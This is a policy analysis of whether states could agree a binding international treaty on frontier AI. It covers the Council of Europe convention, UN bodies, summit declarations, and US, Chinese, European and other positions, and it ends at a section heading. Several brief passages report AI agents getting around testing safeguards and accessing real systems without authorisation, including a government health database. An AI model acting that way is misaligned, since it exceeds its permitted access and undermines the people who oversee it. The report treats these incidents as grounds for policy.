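# Prospects for a Binding International Agreement on Frontier AI, Given States' Positions on Regulation

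## What would make an agreement on frontier AI binding, and what exists now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models, and people all over the world use them. Governments have discussed the risks together since 2023, because a model that helps someone attack a computer network or design a pathogen can do harm far from the country where its developer trained it. Those talks have produced several declarations. Separate negotiations at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, produced the only treaty devoted to AI. The treaty is not yet in force and contains no duty specific to frontier models.

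A binding agreement is a treaty or other instrument that creates obligations under international law for the states that consent to it. Whether states could conclude one on frontier AI depends on what they want from it, which models it would cover, and what makes a text legally binding.

### Where the frontier begins

Lawmakers and diplomats have defined frontier AI in two ways. One is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses that threshold to sort countries. Outside estimates as of 30 July 2026 put the models of Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below it, so the survey treats neither country as host to a frontier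 developer.

Training compute appeals to treaty drafters because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. But it only approximates what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models. As chips get cheaper, it will also cover models that no longer worry anyone.

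An agreement could instead cover models according to their tested capability. The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems that could cause similar harm, but it specifies no test or numerical threshold. A capability-based definition moves with the technology and follows the danger more closely. However, capability can be measured only once a model is at least partly trained, and governments would have to agree on the tests and on who runs them.

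### How a text comes to bind a state

A treaty binds a state only if the state consents, which usually happens in stages. A government first signs the treaty to show that it supports the text and means to consider joining. Ratification, the formal act of accepting the signed treaty as binding, normally follows domestic approval, which in the United States means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Ratification may come years after signature or never happen. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Portfolio's *Aláírni koennyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes this duty as less than full legal commitment but more than a gesture.

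States that have ratified a treaty do not owe one another what it requires until it enters into force, which happens when the treaty's own condition is met, most often a minimum number of ratifications. Reservations and withdrawal also affect how much a treaty binds. A reservation is a statement a state makes on joining that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for itself, where the treaty allows it. Withdrawal, also called denunciation, lets a state leave, usually after a period of notice. A treaty with wide reservations and a short notice period is still binding, but it may constrain a reluctant party very little.

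Summit declarations go through none of these stages. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause serious harm and resolved to study the risks together. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU issued a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI, and 16 companies pledged to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, again including the United States and China, adopted what Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as a nonbinding agreement on human-centric AI.

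The Delhi text drew more support than any of the others, probably partly because it required little. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. A government's support for such a text is weak evidence of what it would ratify.

Company pledges are weaker still as international law, since a company cannot ratify a treaty. In a UK Government (2023) statement from Bletchley, ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recognised the importance of working together on testing new models. China had joined the main declaration but is not listed in this statement. If a company drops such a pledge, no state has broken an international obligation. A government that wants to enforce such pledges has to use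 domestic law.

### Principles first, detailed duties later

When states agree that a problem exists but not on what each should do about it, they sometimes begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols. The standard example is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992. It set a general objective, required countries to report their emissions and created a yearly conference of the parties, but it gave no country a binding numerical target. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, and under the Paris Agreement, adopted in 2015, each country sets its own target.

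Each later instrument needed its own ratifications. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention within months and signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, so its emissions limits never bound what was then the world's largest emitter. A framework convention makes an initial agreement easier to join and keeps the parties talking, but it does not commit them to accept binding limits later.

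### The Council of Europe convention

The one AI treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, follows this model. The Council of Europe began work on it in 2019, four years before the Bletchley summit, by setting up a committee to study whether such a treaty was feasible. Its 46 member states then negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and its preamble notes that further instruments may supplement it.

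Parties must adopt or maintain measures to keep the use and development of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and give people a way to complain and obtain a remedy when an AI system violates their rights. They must also have procedures for identifying and reducing risks, including testing systems before first use "where appropriate". Each party must assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban, but decides for itself whether to impose one.

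These duties apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, which include nearly every frontier developer, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures". The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls this a get-out clause, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. "Exemption" slightly overstates it, because a party that takes the second route must still address the risks in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose, although nobody outside the country decides in advance which measures are enough.

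The treaty also excludes national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

For frontier AI, the research exemption probably matters most. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, and every product built on the model inherits them. Some problems also start before release. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents acting without authorisation against real systems and people during capability tests. The exception for testing might cover such an episode, but it would not obviously cover a training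 run that produces a hazardous model without harming anyone in the process.

The Council of Europe's convention does not single out any class of models by compute or capability. The Council describes it as technology-neutral, so that the text does not become outdated. Its general duty to manage risk covers frontier models, as it covers software that ranks job applicants. A party could meet that duty with strict rules for frontier developers, but the treaty does not require this, because its purpose is to protect rights and democratic institutions wherever AI affects them, rather than to govern the most powerful models specifically.

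The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry showed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three by member states. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If all four ratifications arrived on 10 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

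The EU could move first because it already had a detailed AI law. Its declaration on ratifying commits it to apply the convention to private actors through that law, the AI Act of 2024, which contains duties for developers of general-purpose models. The convention therefore applies to frontier AI in the EU, but through obligations that companies there would have anyway. Portfolio, drawing on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, offers two explanations for why others have been slower to ratify. The first is that getting a treaty through ministries and parliaments is harder than signing it. The second is that entry into force would set up a Conference of the Parties, which could over time shape a shared interpretation of the rules and so narrow each government's freedom at home.

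The treaty gives that body modest powers. It can consult, make recommendations and receive reports from the parties, which must each submit their first within two years of joining. It cannot impose penalties, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty permits only one reservation, which lets federal states limit their obligations to fit the division of powers between their central and regional governments. Any party can leave on about three months' notice.

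China has not signed the convention and currently cannot. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft the text can sign, and China did not help draft it. Other countries can join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Even if the convention fully succeeded on its own terms, it would therefore lack, at least for some time, one of the two countries where companies build the most capable models.

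### The United Nations panel and dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution creating two bodies. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their mandates, which are limited to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research and issues a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a risk but not tell governments which rule to adopt. Its preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act.

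The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days and ends in a summary by its two co-chairs. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis published by EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, and it found little common ground on principles in the governments' statements. For the second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that these will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's broader agreement on digital issues. During that review,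 the General Assembly may also reconsider the mandates of the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue can bind a state. The panel produces assessments, the dialogue produces summaries, and the General Assembly, which created both, can only make recommendations to states on a matter like this. It could open negotiations on a treaty, but each state would still decide whether to ratify the result. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, described binding global frameworks as essentially unachievable in the current political climate. That was in July, before the autumn's proposals for international action.

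### Wanting, accepting and keeping

A UN treaty could also enter into force without binding the states that develop frontier AI. The Loop compares this to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021 but which no nuclear-armed state has joined. That treaty has the text its supporters wanted, but it binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

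This example separates three questions that arguments about an AI treaty tend to confuse: what agreement a state wants, what it would accept, and what it would keep. A state wants the agreement it would write alone. It would usually accept a wider range, including any text it prefers to having no agreement. A government that wants no international duties might still accept a duty to report accidents if its main rival did the same, while one that wants strict limits might refuse a weak text for fear that it would prevent a better one. Keeping an agreement means complying years later, perhaps under another government, even when compliance has become burdensome or others appear to be cheating.

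Canada's record on the Kyoto Protocol shows that a state's speeches, and even its ratification of a treaty, can be poor guides to whether it will comply. Canada ratified the protocol in 2002, its emissions then ran well above its target, and in 2011 it gave notice of withdrawal. For frontier AI, speeches, votes and strategies provide plenty of evidence about what governments want. There is less evidence about what they would accept, and almost none about what they would comply with, because no state has yet had a binding international duty on frontier models.

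## What do the major states say about an international agreement?

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 national statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the same week, more than 20 leaders endorsed a call for international control of frontier models. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the presidents of the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Two more appeals followed in November, from Paris and Barbados.

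These texts are mostly evidence of what governments want, since none is a treaty and few speakers said what they would ratify. Some are still specific enough to compare.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a short statement for other leaders to endorse. It calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It also calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability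 thresholds.

The word "binding" does not appear in the Call, though some press accounts made it sound firmer than it is. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, wrote that the signatories want binding international oversight, and an AFP report in Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*, also referred to binding safety measures. The leaders direct their request for mandatory testing to companies and leave open whether a treaty, a national law or a company's own protocol would make the tests mandatory. As the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds, any testing regime and the institution itself.

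Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That model is ambitious because IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites under binding agreements with states, and the agency can report violations to the Security Council. "Enable verification" could mean something similar for AI, or only helping governments compare test results, so leaders who disagree about inspections could still sign the Call.

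The number of signatories depends on the date. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names. Twenty-one are leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the other is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. By late November, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill counted 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

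Reports have differed over France in particular. The Finnish list of 21 September does not include France, the United Kingdom, the United States or China. Gill later gave a total without naming the states, so his figure cannot show whether France or the United Kingdom has joined since.

The signatories justify the Call by pointing to AI systems that recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Australia, one of the signatories, had a case of its own soon afterwards. On 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, the Center on International Cooperation reports. A government in that position has an interest in hearing about incidents at foreign companies, whether or not it has a domestic frontier developer.

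One objection to the Call is that a treaty would come too late. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies continued as before. He would rather have the EU and the US government enforce existing laws against developers. The two approaches are compatible in principle, but enforcement in Europe and the United States would not reach a Chinese developer that does no business there.

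### The United States: talks but no global rules

Donald Trump took the opposite position at the General Assembly the day after the Call appeared. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Gulf News, and compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change. He also announced that the US government would call the technology "super intelligence", which is why American texts from this autumn use the abbreviation SI.

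On 23 September, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had already rejected global governance of AI at the Delhi summit in February, before the summer's incidents with AI agents, and those incidents did not change the American position.

Kratsios objected to where dialogue might lead, not to dialogue itself, and American officials do attend international meetings on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue in July and emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November meeting in Paris, and the US government planned to send a senior diplomat to the UN summit in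 Barbados.

Trump has given more than one reason for refusing global rules. In the UN speech, he treated international control as wrong in itself, which would rule out almost any treaty with a supervising body. After meeting Xi Jinping later that week, he gave a more practical reason. According to The Irish Times, he said he would rather not integrate with China on AI "because we're leading by a lot". A government that refuses because it is ahead might reconsider if its lead shrank, or if it came to believe an agreement would slow its rival more.

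Trump's remarks on AI regulation in November were mixed. Early in the month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he again opposed global regulation on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Bloomberg, he said in that speech that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The most natural reading of these statements together is that Trump could accept some limits that the United States sets itself or agrees with China, but none set by a world body. He has not said which limits he would accept.

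The US government does sign international texts on AI about supply and growth. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which has a non-binding founding declaration. At the initiative's June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica at that summit. Three months later, the leaders of those three countries and the president of the European Commission signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, so they were working with the United States on chips without sharing its objection to international oversight.

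### China: a framework by consensus

At the same Security Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer coordination of AI strategies, governance and technical standards, and for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", according to The Irish Times. His proposal was close to what Kratsios had rejected on behalf of the United States.

The framework's contents are much less clear. If "consensus-based" means that every participant must agree, China and the United States could each veto any rule. The passages in The Irish Times include no duty to test models, limits on training or inspections. The newspaper concludes that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

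China has also been building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. Agreements that found international organisations are usually treaties, so this one probably carries more legal weight than the autumn declarations. Its substance may be limited, since Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for deepening cooperation on innovation. China's state planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation, in which security governance is only one of eight areas, alongside others such as computing and open ecosystems.

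China did not join the Norwegian-Finnish call, but it does not reject everything in it. It supports a UN role and has agreed with the United States to exchange information about incidents. It may object to verification, or to joining a text that others wrote, but its public statements at the Security Council do not make the reason clear.

Fu criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, a reference to Pax Silica, and said that every country should be free to choose its AI technologies. Xi had said in July that no single country should dominate AI. The US government limits China's access to advanced chips, and on 16 November it added restrictions on remote access to them. While those controls remain, Chinese negotiators may see a limit on frontier training as a second restraint on China, which is behind in AI.

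### The hotline between the United States and China

The United States and China produced the most concrete result of the autumn. After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both on 26 September.

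*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff article, presents the official U.S. and Chinese wordings, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese version keeps the term AI. The shared wording does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or require either side to investigate. The article compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, and the comparison is fair in one respect, because a hotline lets rivals clear up a misunderstanding without limiting what either builds.

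Trump had wanted little more than this. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same view, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks differed in tone. At the White House, he said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

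Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to the summary in Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he said that both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Comparing test methods would give the two governments a shared vocabulary for testing, which they would need before agreeing on a common standard, but it would not oblige either of them to use those methods.

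Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is broader, but the source for it is an interview rather than a joint text.

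BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting that Trump and Xi had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. That claim deserves little weight without an official text, especially since Trump spoke against global regulation on the same day. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

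### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore has come closer than most states to naming a legal instrument. On 26 September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar compares the idea with the UN's climate convention. At the Assembly, Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also called for a common international legal framework, but he gave less detail about institutions.

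Balakrishnan rejected a pause, saying it was too late to call for one given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. Instead he wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He suggested a new institution might set common technical standards, and cited the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates global telecommunications.

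The telecommunications agency mostly helps networks work together, which states want anyway, while the IAEA checks whether states are keeping promises that some would like to break. A framework convention could start with technical coordination and leave verification to a later protocol. Balakrishnan spoke of exploring a convention, but he did not say which kind of work he had in mind or propose a text.

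### Europe and the Paris Call

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed the Norwegian-Finnish call from the start. The EU had taken a similar position in July, when Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, told the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva that governments needed a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU has already ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, which takes it further than any other major power in accepting treaty obligations on AI in general. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit any member state, though, as France's absence from the September list shows.

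France instead turned to the Security Council, using its presidency to convene the meeting of 23 September. French officials argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The argument matters legally because the Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose obligations on all UN members without each having to ratify them. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto its decisions, so no binding resolution on frontier AI could pass against American opposition.

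On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with a group of governments and companies. The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which draws on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. All of these states except France had already endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish call.

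The Paris text is more detailed about what developers should do. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account. Developers of advanced models commit to publishing what they know about their systems' capabilities, limits and risks, letting qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, creating ways to interrupt their operation, and strengthening internal oversight. Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common evaluation framework, building on an existing international network for advanced AI measurement, and put non-sensitive results in a public repository.

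The signatories also promise better early warning and notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers. The signatories promise to clarify who is responsible when an AI system causes large-scale harm, including across borders. This clarification could eventually matter a great deal to countries that use frontier models but have no power over the companies that build them.

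The Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement gives no timetable and no sanctions. As with the Norwegian-Finnish call, the list of signatories has grown and the counts differ. Shortly before the Barbados summit, Gill gave 17 states and 10 developers. dpa-AFX reports that Macron, in a video message to the summit, gave 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Counting leaders rather than states may partly explain the difference. In the same message, Macron suggested making market access conditional on the Call's principles.

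### The United Kingdom and Japan

The United Kingdom and Japan took part in the Paris meeting but were not among the first six states to sign. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so it could bring together most of the governments that matter to an agreement, but its declarations do not bind its members.

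Three days later, the United Kingdom signed a bilateral text with Norway. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers undertook to explore sharing best practices on testing and evaluation and making international governance of advanced AI "more complementary and interoperable". The statement expressly creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. So the British government is willing to cooperate on testing but has not asked for an international duty to test.

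Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi likewise supported more exchange between countries on risk assessment and pointed to Japan's AI safety institute. According to Libnanews, she added that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. This fits Japan's earlier diplomacy. During its 2023 G7 presidency, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary reporting framework for companies. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the process in the texts that G7 leaders adopted in June.

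### India and Russia

India and Russia said less about frontier AI in the autumn's main declarations. Neither is on the first list for the Norwegian-Finnish call or among the first signatories of the Paris Call. India hosted the February summit in Delhi, which produced a voluntary declaration, and joined the G7's June discussions as one of France's partner countries. Neither event shows whether India would accept binding duties.

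The best evidence for India and Russia is older. In July 2025, the BRICS group, which includes both countries along with Brazil, China and South Africa, declared in Rio de Janeiro that AI governance should have the United Nations at its core and should respect national laws. That puts India and Russia on China's side in its disagreement with the United States over the UN's role. The declaration is little evidence of what either country would accept on testing or inspection. South Africa later signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, which shows that BRICS members can differ on such questions.

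### The Global South and the Bridgetown appeal

Many developing countries came to these discussions with other priorities. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some of them had pushed back when others raised AI safety, because they suspected it was a way to deny them a useful technology, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had divided countries into haves and have-nots. They wanted to talk about access and development. Dwan now sees more agreement that states need to discuss safety and risk management, but she describes it as very new.

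The consultations before July's Global Dialogue show the same priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. The signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call want to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and they ask that all regions have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign. A treaty that contained only restrictions would probably attract fewer countries like these, which are interested in regulating frontier developers but also have more immediate needs.

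On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* reports that the framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, minimum transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models.

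Gill said before the summit that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* likewise describes the aim as common principles and methods that states could adapt. Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terminology without a one-size-fits-all model, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

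The summit produced no negotiated outcome and excluded military uses of AI. Guterres has said he will recommend giving AI control particular attention. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

Some small states want more than a framework of this kind. At Bridgetown, Mottley discussed what should happen if an AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She supported holding the developer accountable and agreed that a government should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. Most countries would struggle to handle such an attack. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams between them, while low-income countries have six.

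### Disagreement about which risks matter

Governments can endorse "AI safety" together while worrying about different things. The Paris signatories prioritise cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. Balakrishnan shares the concerns about weapons and control but adds political and socio-economic disruption. Fu worries about a few powers monopolising the technology, while many developing countries worry about being left without it. Mottley and Guterres worry about power moving from states to a small number of companies. Trump seems to worry most about losing the American lead, whether to China or through regulation.

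These differences affect what an agreement would have to contain. Testing models before release addresses misuse and some loss-of-control risks, but it doesn't help countries that cannot afford the technology. Sharing chips and expertise would help with access, but could worry governments that fear misuse. Even the phrase "human control", which Xi, Stubb and Balakrishnan all use in some form, can mean control over a nuclear launch, an AI agent on a company's network or the direction of the whole industry. Negotiators might need years to define the phrase, even if they quickly agree to use it.

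### Positions on five questions

The table below compares positions on international measures. "Supports" means a government has endorsed the measure in general terms, which is not a promise to ratify a treaty. "Mixed" means it has backed a weaker or narrower version. "No stated position" means the declarations and speeches discussed above leave its position unclear. Dates are those of the evidence and are in 2026 unless another year is given.

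| State or body | Mandatory testing before release | Incident reporting | Limits on training or capability | Inspection by an international body | UN role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes (19 Nov) | Mixed (25 Sep) | Opposes (19 Nov) | Opposes (22 Sep) | Opposes (23 Sep) |
| China | No stated position | Mixed (26 Sep) | No stated position | No stated position | Supports (23 Sep) |
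| European Commission, Germany, Norway, Finland, Kenya, South Africa | Supports (21 Sep) | Supports (21 Sep) | Mixed (21 Sep) | Mixed (21 Sep) | Supports (21 Sep) |
| Singapore | Supports (26 Sep) | Supports (21 Sep) | Mixed (26 Sep) | Mixed (21 Sep) | Supports (26 Sep) |
| France | Mixed (9 Nov) | Supports (9 Nov) | No stated position | No stated position | Supports (23 Sep) |
| United Kingdom | Mixed (9 Nov) | Mixed (9 Nov) | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position |
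| Japan | Mixed (9 Nov) | Mixed (9 Nov) | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position |
| India | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | Supports (Jul 2025) |
| Russia | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | Supports (Jul 2025) |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Three of the American entries are based on Trump's general rejection of global regulation and control, because he has not spoken about each measure separately. The American entry under the UN covers only a governing role for the UN, since the US government does take part in UN discussions. The signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call count as mixed on limits because they want states to meet when models cross a threshold, but do not say that development should then stop. They count as mixed on inspection because they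 ask only to explore an institution that could enable verification.

The British and Japanese entries on testing and incidents are the least well supported. They rest on the French presidency's statement that participants in Paris agreed on stronger independent evaluation and common standards for reporting incidents. According to the same statement, the participants, who included Bessent, saw a need for an international governance framework. That is hard to reconcile with what Trump said ten days later, so the statement may overstate how much each government accepted.

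The positions overlap most on incident reporting. No government in the table opposes it, and all but India and Russia have backed some version. The United States and China want a channel between themselves, while the signatories of the two calls want reports to circulate more widely. For a wider arrangement, states would need to agree on what counts as an incident and who receives the reports, and the United States would have to be persuaded that the arrangement isn't global governance.

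States' positions overlap less on testing. The American and British governments, the Paris signatories and, by Bessent's account, China are willing to compare testing methods or develop common ones, but far fewer have asked for an international duty to test before release. The overlap on human control of major military decisions could also be important, but the UN's Global Dialogue covers only non-military AI. States have discussed autonomous weapons separately since 2014, under a convention on especially inhumane weapons, and Goldberg reports a recent setback in efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

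The other three questions offer much less basis for an agreement. None of these governments has clearly endorsed an international limit on training, and the most any has supported on inspection is exploring an institution that could make verification possible. A UN role has wide support, including China's, but the United States opposes it.

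## How far do states' own AI rules and strategies converge?

A government that already requires developers to test their models would give up little by promising other states that it will keep doing so. Domestic law is therefore some guide to what a state could accept in a treaty, and usually a better one than speeches, because laws take effort to pass and enforce. If many states had much the same rules for frontier models, negotiators could write the shared rules into a treaty. Where the rules differ, a treaty would require at least one state to change its own.

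### Measuring convergence

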